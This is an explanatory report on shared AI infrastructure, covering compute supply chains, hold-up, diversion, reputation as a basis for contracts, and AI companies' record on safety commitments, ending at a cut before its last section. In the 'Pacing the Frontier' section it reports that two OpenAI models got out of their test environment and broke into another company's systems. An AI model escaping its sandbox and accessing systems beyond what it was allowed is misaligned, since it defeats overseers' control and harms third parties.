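# Protecting shared AI infrastructure: compute, data centres and evaluation facilities

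## What is shared AI infrastructure, and what can go wrong with it?

Shared AI infrastructure consists of the chips, data centres, cloud services and test facilities that many organisations rely on to build, run and check artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it supplies compute, the processing power used to train, test and run models. Few organisations own all the equipment they need. A company that trains a model often rents the machines, and the people who test that model for dangerous abilities may need the developer's permission to use it and a cloud company's machines to run the tests. Safety work therefore depends on arrangements between organisations with different interests, and those arrangements have to last for years.

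### The chain from chip to test

*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, names Nvidia as the best-known designer of AI chips and also lists Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most designers have no factories and send their plans to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC combines each processor with high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive component supplied by specialist makers.

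The finished chips go into servers, and the servers into racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, so it needs liquid cooling. A data centre is the group of buildings that supplies the racks with power, cooling and network connections. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of construction and equipment for one OpenAI site, in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion and the building time at around two years.

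A data centre's operator can use the compute itself or rent it out over the network, as cloud providers do. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known in the industry as hyperscalers, run the largest general-purpose clouds. A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* gives CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda Labs as examples, and Epoch AI counts CoreWeave as the largest. Their customers include AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models and offer them to the public. Some companies fill several roles in the supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and develops the Gemini models.

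An evaluation facility consists of the staff, secure systems, compute and model access needed to test an AI model independently of its developer. It need not be a single building. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what such testing requires. Besides compute, testers need sets of test questions, software to run and score them, and access to the model's inputs and outputs, and for some tests to its internal workings. They also need funding and agreements that keep all this available over time. Even an independent facility therefore depends on the developer for access to the model it tests.

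### Why safety depends on it

A part of this chain matters for safety if tests run on it, if somebody can apply rules through it, or if it stores dangerous models. A large data centre may meet all three conditions.

An evaluator without secure compute and model access may design an excellent test but be unable to run it, or to repeat it when the next model comes out. In a 2025 joint exercise by a network of government AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself. According to the reports, the exercise's lead ran the Kenyan tasks.

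*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules are easier to apply through the companies that provide compute than at some other points. These companies sit between the chip makers and the developers, each typically serves several AI firms, and their records already show which customers use enough compute to be building an advanced model. The paper suggests these companies could secure the models on their machines, keep records of how customers use compute, check who the customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines and banks already do comparable work for governments when they verify passengers or record payments.

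A provider can probably use billing and basic technical data to distinguish training a large model from running one, and to estimate how much compute each took. When Heim and colleagues wrote, a provider needed direct access to the customer's code and data to tell what data went into the training, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

The remaining reason is that these sites store trained models. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The machines that hold the file need security that matches this risk, which is difficult at this scale. Thousands of people from several organisations help to build the biggest sites, and Epoch AI points out that vetting them all is hard. The sites are also hard to hide, because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images.

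### Withdrawn access and reopened terms

The simplest failure is that a supplier takes back its capacity. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which has its own AI business, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for compute at the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. In May, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, SpaceX's chief executive Elon Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease followed by the notice period. He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out, and said that if compute became very scarce, SpaceX "might need it back".

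The two companies have since changed the terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter analysis of both companies' filings, reports that there are now two agreements, with notice possible from January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other. SpaceX has not taken anything back, but as of December 2026 an agreement could end as early as April 2027, which leaves little time for a developer planning a year of training and testing.

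Customers can also withdraw, which need not involve bad faith. Nscale, a British data-centre company, bought a site at Loughton, near London, on the understanding that Microsoft would lease the finished facility and its roughly 23,000 Nvidia chips. Microsoft pulled out in October 2026 over problems with the power supply, leaving Nscale with the site but without its tenant (Orru, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale U.K. data-center deal over power-supply issues*).

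Evaluators work with smaller sums and less secure resources. Many rely on credits, which are free allowances of compute or model use that a company grants for a limited time. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, all of which ran on time-limited resources. One of them, a language benchmark called IrokoBench, depended on five separate short-term sources. None of the five projects that measured models' capabilities documented compute that would last beyond the current project, although benchmarking has to continue as new models appear.

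A supplier can profit from being able to end a deal even if it doesn't want to end it. Much of the spending in this industry is sunk investment, which the investor cannot recover if the arrangement behind it ends. A developer's engineers may spend months adapting software to one supplier's machines and security procedures. Data-centre operators sink far larger sums. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* notes that they must spend billions well before they have signed enough customers to finance the building. Hold-up is the practice of demanding better terms once the other side has made a sunk investment.

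Price rises suggest how this might look in practice, though the evidence is ambiguous. In September 2026 Nebius announced that pay-as-you-go rates for selected Nvidia chips would go up by 17 to 21 per cent, its second increase in three months, according to CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. Demand was surging and CoreWeave was also signing contracts at higher prices, so the increase may simply have reflected a tight market. Even so, a customer who had built everything around Nebius's machines had less choice about paying it than one who could move. The effect also depended heavily on the customer's contract. When Nebius raised prices on a related service, the notices described in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Extends Gains After 5-Day Winning Streak* exempted existing contracts and scheduled reservations.

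Hold-up does damage even when it never happens. Suppose a developer would have to spend 70 units of money to fit a safety-testing system to one supplier's cluster (a large group of chips that work together). The finished system would be worth 100 to the developer on that cluster but only 20 elsewhere, because most of the fitting would have to be redone. The project is worth doing, since it produces 100 at a cost of 70.

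Now suppose that the supplier can renegotiate the price of using the cluster after the work is finished, and that it has no other valuable use for the capacity. By then the developer has spent the 70 and can't recover it, so it doesn't affect the bargaining. The parties bargain over what they gain by staying together, which is 100 − 20 = 80. If they split that equally, the developer gets the 20 it could have had anyway plus 40, or 60 in all. That is less than the 70 it spent, so a developer that foresees this will not invest.

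The supplier loses too. It hoped for 40 and gets nothing, but the developer would have accepted any price below 30 if the supplier could have committed to it beforehand. The result depends on how closely the system is tied to a single cluster. If the system were worth 40 elsewhere, the developer would keep 40 + 30 = 70 and break even. If it were worth more than 40, the developer would build it. A stronger bargaining position would also help, because the developer breaks even if it gets five-eighths of the gain instead of half. In practice, such losses are hard to observe because the testing system is never built.

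Companies often try to prevent hold-up by agreeing the price in advance, but almost any long agreement is an incomplete contract, one that does not say what happens in every event that matters. A new generation of chips may arrive, the grid may fail to deliver the power, or a government may change its export rules. Older kinds of infrastructure have the same problem. Gómez-Ibáñez and Liu (2022), in *Who Should Provide Infrastructure?*, describe how governments award contracts of perhaps 10 or 30 years to build and run facilities that are costly, durable and impossible to move. These contracts work well only if they anticipate all the important developments, which becomes less likely the longer they run. When they fail to do so, the parties have to renegotiate, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether that is a sensible response to changed circumstances or hold-up.

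### Diversion and neglected upkeep

Diversion means passing chips, or remote access to them, to users who are barred from having them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, changing the rules repeatedly. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers still brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. (The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is a common unit for measuring computing power.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. The range is wide, as one would expect when both buyers and sellers conceal the trade.

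A barred user can rent chips under another name instead of importing them. A permitted customer can also turn its capacity to a barred use, for example by training a model without reporting it as the law requires. When a supplier withdraws access or holds a customer up, the customer knows and can complain. Diversion is harder to deal with because everyone in the transaction may be content while the harm falls on outsiders, so detection depends on checks by somebody with no stake in the sale.

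Shared infrastructure can also fail less visibly, when nobody pays for its upkeep. Suppose that maintaining a shared set of tests costs 10 a year and is worth 4 to each of five users. Together they gain 20, so the work is worth paying for, but no single user will pay 10 to gain 4, and each would prefer that the others paid. Digital resources need upkeep too. One person's copy of a dataset takes nothing away from anybody else's, but Garrido-Merchán (2026), drawing on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that someone still has to provide the scarce labour and money needed to host, document and curate it.

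*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) shows how much labour went into maintaining a public collection of more than 70 AI tests over eight months. Volunteers in five-week groups convert published tests into working code. They check that the results fall within 5 per cent of the original ones, and repeat manual checks whenever the code changes. To save money they often check only a sample, capped at $100 or 10 to 20 per cent of the data, and so may miss rare but important cases. The UK's AI Security Institute paid for development and maintenance, and the charity Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers. The collection has not been neglected, but two funders support work that many other organisations can use, and Abbas and colleagues call for sustained, coordinated funding.

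Other shared software has had less reliable support. llama.cpp is a program that lets people run openly published AI models on their own machines. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), early investment in ggml.ai, the company behind it, helped for a time but did not pay indefinitely for full-time maintenance or the checking of new releases. The Rust Foundation, which supports the programming language Rust, complains that many large commercial users use its public code library without contributing to its running costs. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) reports that AI coding tools have increased the pressure on such libraries, which a small number of staff and volunteers keep running.

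### Five sources of protection

For railways, water and electricity, governments have moved between private contracts, regulated prices and public ownership since the nineteenth century, as Gómez-Ibáñez and Liu recount. Those who depend on AI infrastructure can look to five sources of protection:

- Reputation protects a promise when breaking it would cost the promiser more in future business than it gains now.
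- A contract gives the injured party a claim that it can take to a court or an arbitrator.
- Ownership brings residual control, the right to decide whatever contract and law leave open.
- Regulation places duties on suppliers and users whether or not they have agreed to them, with penalties for those who fail to comply.
- Hardware can carry a restriction inside it, in the form of a feature built into or installed with a chip that reports on its use or limits it.

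## When does reputation keep a promise, and has it done so in AI?

Reputation is the least expensive of these protections because it needs no court, owner or inspector. Economists call a promise that rests on the fear of losing future business a self-enforcing agreement. Whether a particular promise is self-enforcing depends partly on whether that future business is worth more than the gain from breaking the promise.

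### The condition for a self-enforcing agreement

Suppose a cloud company earns more each year by keeping a customer than it would from the same capacity if the relationship ended. The difference is its yearly surplus, S. A gain next year counts for less than the same gain today, so the company gives it a weight δ (delta) between 0 and 1. Next year's surplus is then worth δS today, the following year's δ²S, and so on.

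Let V be the value today of this whole future. Next year's surplus is worth δS today. Everything after that will be worth V next year, because the future will look the same then as it does now, so it is worth δV today. Therefore V = δS + δV, which gives V = δS/(1 − δ).

Now let D be the one-time gain from breaking the promise, for example by taking reserved chips away from the customer and renting them to somebody who will pay more. If the customer would then leave for good, the company keeps its promise as long as

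D ≤ δS/(1 − δ).

*Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (MacLeod, 2006), a review of the economic literature, covers the case where both parties can cheat. The buyer may have promised a bonus for good work, and the seller a refund for bad work. For reputation to keep both promises, the bonus and refund together must not exceed the discounted value of continuing the relationship, summed over both parties. How they divide that value at the outset matters less, because they can adjust the price until each has enough to lose.

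A modest promise, with D = 5, S = 1 and δ = 0.95, holds because the future is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19, nearly four times the gain from cheating. But however well the parties behave, the customer may go bankrupt or build its own data centre. If the relationship therefore has only a 70 per cent chance of surviving each year, the company weights next year's surplus by 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, and the future is worth only 0.665/0.335, or about 2. The promise then fails, although the gain from cheating is still 5. For the promise to hold, the yearly chance of survival would have to be at least about 88 per cent.

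Reputation protects large facilities less well, because a single decision can involve so much money. Let D = 100, S = 10 and δ = 0.9. An operator could make 100 by turning a whole site over to a new bidder, while its dealings with its present partners bring in a surplus of 10 a year. Those future dealings are worth 9/0.1 = 90, slightly less than the gain from cheating, so the promise fails. Even the 90 assumes that every partner would leave. If only half did, the operator would lose 5 a year, and cheating would put just 45 at risk.

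### Why the threat may be weak

So far the customer has noticed the breach at once. With the modest promise, the company might instead pocket 5 every year until the customer finds out. If that happens immediately, the company gains 5 and loses 19. If it takes three more years, the company gains about 18.5 in today's money and loses about 16.3, so cheating pays. This matters for AI infrastructure because some promises are much easier to check than others. A developer knows within minutes that a supplier has cut off its chips, but it may never learn whether the supplier vetted everyone who can reach the servers.

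Better information can make reputation more effective. MacLeod describes a study of restaurants in Los Angeles County, where officials already inspected every kitchen and closed those that fell below a minimum standard. A new law required restaurants to display their grades, without changing the inspections. Diners took notice, restaurants became cleaner, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell significantly. Reputation brought about these improvements, but it relied on public inspections and a law requiring restaurants to disclose the results.

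A known end date also weakens reputation. In the last year of a relationship, there is no future business to lose. Even with five years left, the future business in the modest example is worth 4.3, less than the 5 gained by cheating. If both sides expect cheating in the last year, they have less reason to behave well the year before, and so on. In strict theory, this reasoning extends back to the first day, so the two sides never cooperate.

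People are less ruthless than this. MacLeod reports that in laboratory games with repeated rounds, they generally cooperate at first and begin to cheat near the end. One explanation is that a few people keep their word regardless, and the rest gain by imitating them until the game is nearly over. A lease with a fixed end date also has a last period, unless both sides expect to renew it.

The customer's threat to leave also has to be believable. Suppose the customer still had to place 80 per cent of its business with the supplier after a broken promise. In the modest example, the supplier would then lose only 0.2 a year, worth 3.8 in all, so it would break its promise to gain 5. Developers who have fitted their software to one supplier's machines may well be in this position.

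A promise that was safe when the parties made it may not stay safe. *The Role of Repeated Interactions, Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational [Sub]Contracting* (Gil and Marion, 2009) draws on the work of the economist Benjamin Klein, who wrote of a self-enforcing range, the conditions under which the gain from a breach stays below the value of the relationship. In the modest example, the range extends to D = 19. If a chip shortage pushes up rents until the supplier could gain 20 by reselling the customer's capacity, the promise falls outside the range, even if nobody meant to cheat when they signed. The customer would also find it hardest to replace the capacity during a shortage. Elon Musk described a promise with this kind of limit when he said that SpaceX might need its Colossus capacity back if compute became very scarce.

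Not every failure is a breach, however. A data centre may open late because its grid connection is late, and a customer who left after every such failure would lose useful relationships. MacLeod suggests that when innocent failures are common, a supplier's reputation should depend on whether it corrects them. Some evidence comes from the Indian software industry, where firms in long relationships expected each party to correct its own errors.

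### What older trades show

Merchants in medieval long-distance trade faced the same problem, because they had to entrust goods to agents who might disappear with them. The economic historian Avner Greif, whose work MacLeod summarises, found that two groups solved it differently. The Maghribi traders kept track of one another's dealings, so an agent who cheated one merchant stood to lose the whole group's business. The Genoese paid agents well enough that they would not want to risk dismissal.

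Both solutions fit the condition above. The Genoese raised S within a single relationship, which cost them money. The Maghribi increased the number of partners who would punish a cheat, which required them to share information and act on it. AI developers probably could not copy the Maghribi easily. They compete with one another, and a developer short of compute has a reason to accept capacity that a supplier has just taken from a rival.

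Gil and Marion tested the theory more directly, using 5,120 auctions for highway contracts in California between 1996 and 2005. Contractors had to name their main subcontractors when they bid, so the researchers could count how often each pair had worked together. Projects often change after the contract is awarded, and a subcontractor can use the changes to demand more money. A contractor who trusts its subcontractors not to do this can bid lower.

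Contractors with more past dealings bid lower and entered more auctions. But where the state had no contracts coming up in the same area within a year, past dealings had no detectable effect on bids or entry. Work due between one and two years ahead made no difference. If familiarity alone had made the pairs more efficient, the benefit should have appeared even when no more work was coming.

In most industries, partners who work well together give each other more business, so it is hard to tell whether the prospect of business causes the good behaviour or results from it. The California setting helps to separate the two, because the state's need for roads did not depend on how well a contractor got on with a subcontractor. The published version, *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting* (Gil and Marion, 2013), reports the same pattern. Neither version has direct data on broken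 promises, only on the bids of firms that presumably feared them. Still, the one-year horizon is worrying for anyone who hopes that reputation will protect a data centre for a decade.

Manufacturing offers a more hopeful case. Bernstein's *Private Ordering, Social Capital, and Network Governance in Procurement Contracts* examines how large manufacturers in the American Midwest deal with their parts suppliers. Suppliers invest heavily in serving a particular buyer, and the relationships last for years, yet the parties rarely use the courts. Many of their master agreements do not state a quantity, so there is nothing to enforce until the buyer sends an order and the supplier accepts it. Damages are often capped at the contract price or a low multiple of it.

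A buyer can punish a supplier mainly by ending the relationship, but it has reasons to do so sparingly. Finding and approving a new supplier is expensive. One manager told interviewers that their company stayed with poor performers because it had designed its products around their parts. If a buyer dropped suppliers too readily, others would also become unwilling to invest in serving it. This may be why buyers often reimburse a supplier's spending when they end a deal, whatever the cause.

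Bernstein stresses that extensive formal arrangements support reputation here. Buyers put suppliers through qualification programmes, score their performance, inspect their plants and require them to trace the causes of defects. Buyers often own the specialised tools in the supplier's factory, which reduces the scope for hold-up. Firms begin with simpler work and take on joint projects as they learn about each other. News of misconduct may also reach other firms in the network. In effect, these manufacturers have dealt with several of the weaknesses in the previous section by detecting breaches early, ordering repeatedly and not buying too much from any one supplier. A developer that rents one enormous site for several years can't easily order repeatedly or limit its reliance on one supplier.

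Sunk investment can even make a promise stronger. In section one's example of a safety-testing system, the developer's investment exposed it to hold-up. *Investing in a Relationship* (Halac, 2015) models a second effect of such investment. One party, say an employer, invests money before the relationship begins, and the investment yields returns only while the relationship lasts. A larger investment makes the relationship more valuable, so the employer has more to lose by breaking a promise to pay for good work. The worker therefore finds the promise more believable and tries harder.

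Suppose the operator of the large facility installs equipment that is useful only to its present partners and raises the yearly surplus from 10 to 12. The future surplus is then worth 108 instead of 90. This exceeds the temptation of 100, so a promise that would have failed now holds. In Halac's model, this second effect can lead the employer to invest more under informal promises than under an enforceable contract, and can leave the two parties better off in total.

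The effect is strongest when the investor can set the terms and the other side can see the returns on the investment. If the other side can't see the returns, it has less reason to trust the promise, although it also finds it harder to demand a share of them. A developer that has spent heavily on fitting its software to a dominant supplier's cluster may be in a weaker position, because it has made the investment but the supplier sets the terms.

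Good courts can help reputation keep a promise, but they can also weaken it. Suppose that trust gives each side a surplus of 1 a year, and that after a breach they could carry on under a court-enforced contract worth 0.9. A party that cheats then loses only 0.1 a year, worth 1.9 in the modest example. This is less than the 5 it gains by cheating, so it cheats. MacLeod cites theoretical work showing that better enforcement can undermine informal agreements in this way. He also cites studies in which the two support each other, for instance because firms can rely on the law with a new partner until they learn to trust that partner. The evidence on which effect is more common was mixed when he wrote.

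### The record of AI companies' commitments

Companies rarely publish enough about their supply agreements for outsiders to tell how often they keep them. Their safety commitments are better documented, and show what AI companies have done when they had little to lose except their reputation. The test is imperfect because companies make these commitments to governments and the public, who can't punish a breach by cancelling an order.

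In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13.

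Companies scored worst on the commitment closest to shared infrastructure. They had promised to protect the weights of unreleased models through cybersecurity, programmes to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the files. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements quiet. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models of their own. But the scores do show that outsiders could not tell whether most companies had kept this promise, since the White House had set up no way of monitoring it. A company that neglected its security could expect nobody outside to notice, at least until a theft occurred.

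The leading developers, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 per cent. That would be consistent with the theory, since these companies deal repeatedly with one another and with governments and have well-known names to protect. But they might equally have scored well because the commitments suited them best.

A year later, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies went further. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came near that level. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

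Most of the companies did publish, though. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. The frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, and describe how each company will test and control its most capable systems. This promise was fairly easy to check, because anyone can see whether a document exists.

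It is harder to say what the documents commit their publishers to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria, many drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers accept may be natural in a young field. They also found the wording too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company risks little by making a vague promise, and not much more by breaking it, because it can always dispute that it did.

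By mid-2026 several companies had also changed their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of seven experts to grade the main developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and evidence up to early June. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger levels the companies had set. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The panel urged Anthropic to reverse the changes in the third version of its safety policy.

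Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the index, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The Chinese company Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu, still had no published framework two years later. An advocacy group chose the small panel that gave the grades, and another panel might be more generous. There is much less room for opinion about whether a company has amended a published pledge.

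A company that revises its policy openly, rather than breaching it in secret, gives critics a chance to object, and it may have good reasons for the change. Pausing alone might achieve little, for example, if a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway. But a promise offers little protection to those who rely on it if the company can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome. The retreat also came where one would expect from Klein's reasoning. A company loses more by pausing alone as its rivals improve, and the pledges were weakest where there was the most to lose by keeping them.

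Companies have kept other promises. Wang and colleagues found that for six of the eight White House commitments, at least one company earned every available point. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with publishing the instructions it gives its models, and OpenAI with regularly reporting on misuse it has disrupted. It praises Google DeepMind's hidden watermarks, which identify AI-generated material, and notes that Meta pays outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. Reputation may partly explain these practices, because they are visible, they cost little compared with delaying a major model, and a company can point to them when competing for customers or staff.

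The law probably explains some of these frameworks too. The institute observes that five developers published or expanded theirs as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, and Stelling and colleagues had already noted that new legislation was making such frameworks part of its reporting requirements. A company that publishes a framework in 2026 may be keeping its Seoul promise, preparing for a regulator, or both. We can't tell these motives apart from the record, so it would be a mistake to count every recent framework as a success for reputation.

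### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 a large group of employees of the leading AI companies said publicly that individual restraint was not enough. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signers write that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace.

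Fortune (2026) reported that the letter appeared on 28 July and had more than 1,200 signatures within a day. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of these signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. People chose whether to sign, and nearly half of those who did worked at one company, so the list can't show what the average AI employee thinks.

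*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that the call came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two models had got out of their test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements supporting the idea of pacing. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

The letter asks for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, and the signers disagree about what those means should be. It does not call for an immediate slowdown, although some headlines suggested it did. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes from the signers' personal comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.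 John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a co-founder of OpenAI, would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

Could AI developers slow down through a self-enforcing agreement? Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose that two developers each earn 3 a year if both go slowly and 2 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single year, each earns more by racing, whatever the other does.

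If the two developers play year after year, a mutual promise to go slowly may hold. A developer that breaks it gains 5 − 3 = 2 at once but loses 3 − 2 = 1 in every later year, because its rival starts racing too. The condition becomes 2 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which holds if δ is at least two-thirds. Two reasonably patient companies could therefore restrain each other without a government, if each could see what the other was doing.

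That condition is hard to meet, since a company can train a model for months without announcing it. A mutual promise is also most fragile in the situation that worries its signers most, where automated research turns one year's head start into a lasting lead. The gain from racing would then be much larger than 2, and the rival might never be able to retaliate.

Schulman's preference for voluntary mechanisms has some support among politicians. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on its website in September urges the leading developers to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for the pace of their work. It presents the framework as an addition to government action, on the grounds that AI is likely to move faster than legislation. Outside verification would address the problem of detecting violations late, but it would not reduce what a developer gains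 by breaking the agreement.

Others would rely on the state from the start. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals that appeared about a week after the employees' letter, includes a rule requiring developers to use at least a fixed share of their compute, perhaps 70 per cent, to serve outside customers. That would leave less compute for building new models but let the companies keep earning money. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check how the compute was used. According to the proposal, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might suffice if the government were willing to impose harsh enough penalties.

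## How do AI supply chains differ from ordinary trade?

Reputation deters cheating best in the kind of trade described in economics textbooks. A baker buys flour every week from one of a dozen mills. The baker notices a bad sack within a day, can switch mills the following week, and can take a serious dispute to a local court. A mill that cheats risks losing years of orders to gain the price of one delivery.

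AI developers buy scarce compute from a handful of companies, some of which sell rival models. Their deals are very large and infrequent, and cover both chips that become outdated within years and buildings that last for decades. Governments may intervene at any stage. Most of these differences from ordinary trade weaken the incentive to keep promises, but some strengthen it.

### Few suppliers and few customers

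A developer that can no longer buy from one chip designer can switch to another, but it will probably still depend on the same factories. Nearly every major family of AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, was due to move to a single TSMC manufacturing process in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). Anthropic told investors about this dependence in the prospectus for its initial public offering in November 2026. Most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity is in Taiwan, and according to Financial Express's summary of the prospectus, new factories elsewhere may not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future.

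The choice of cloud companies is only slightly wider. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a German analysis for investors, puts OpenAI's commitments to five suppliers at more than $730 billion, three-quarters of it with Oracle and Microsoft. A customer that relies so heavily on two companies can't easily threaten to switch suppliers.

The suppliers depend on a few customers too. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a newsletter's tally of signed compute contracts, attributes nearly nine-tenths of their value to the two developers. The German analysis estimates that OpenAI could make up as much as 45 per cent of the orders Oracle has yet to fulfil. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to September 2026, almost 11 per cent of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de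 OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). A supplier this dependent on one customer could lose a lot of future business by treating it badly, so mutual dependence can partly replace the competition that restrains suppliers in ordinary trade.

Because the market is so small, customers also hear quickly when a supplier breaks a promise. When Elon Musk said that SpaceX might need its capacity back, every other potential customer could read it. Those short of compute might still sign with SpaceX, but they would know to ask for longer notice.

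Mutual dependence can also make it harder to enforce a contract with a customer. OpenAI may account for nearly half of Oracle's orders, so Oracle could hardly cut it off, and OpenAI might well obtain easier terms if it ran short of money. Investors have noticed suppliers' exposure to OpenAI. CoreWeave's shares fell 12 per cent on 4 December 2026 after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*), although a dispute over Nvidia was also unsettling the market that day.

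### Scarce capacity

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June 2026 that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang (2026), *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Two months later Nvidia said its customers' forecasts suggested demand would double the following year, while its suppliers could support growth of about 70 per cent (Tom's Hardware (2026), *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*). By November Nvidia had raised the 70 per cent figure to 75 per cent, and demand still exceeded supply.

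A shortage makes breaking a promise more profitable, and it also reduces what the supplier loses when the customer leaves. That loss depends on S, the supplier's yearly surplus from keeping the customer. Suppose the customer pays 10 a year. In a slack market, the machines would stand idle for a while after the customer left, so the supplier could expect to earn only 9 a year from them. S is then 1, and with δ = 0.95 the customer's future business is worth 19 to the supplier.

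In a shortage, a replacement customer might pay 9.8 straight away. S then falls to 0.2 and the value of the future business falls to 3.8. That is less than the 5 the supplier would gain by breaking its promise, so it would break it. If the replacement would pay more than 10, the supplier has no reason to keep the original customer except its reputation with others.

A ten-year agreement may have to last through both a shortage and a glut. In a shortage, customers are more likely to keep their promises, because a developer that fails to pay may find no other machines. In a glut, customers could leave or demand lower prices, and suppliers with half-empty buildings would be the ones needing the agreement's protection.

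Nvidia's conduct suggests that suppliers can keep their promises in a shortage. Its costs rose during 2026, but it honoured existing orders at the old prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the following quarter. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, a fall of three percentage points would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion.

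These were purchase orders, so Nvidia may have been considering the law as well as its reputation. Still, it has good reason not to anger the large cloud companies, because they buy from it every year and several of them design their own chips. It could also afford the gesture, because it had just made a quarterly profit of $65 billion, and it plans to charge new prices in its next financial year.

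### Suppliers that are also rivals

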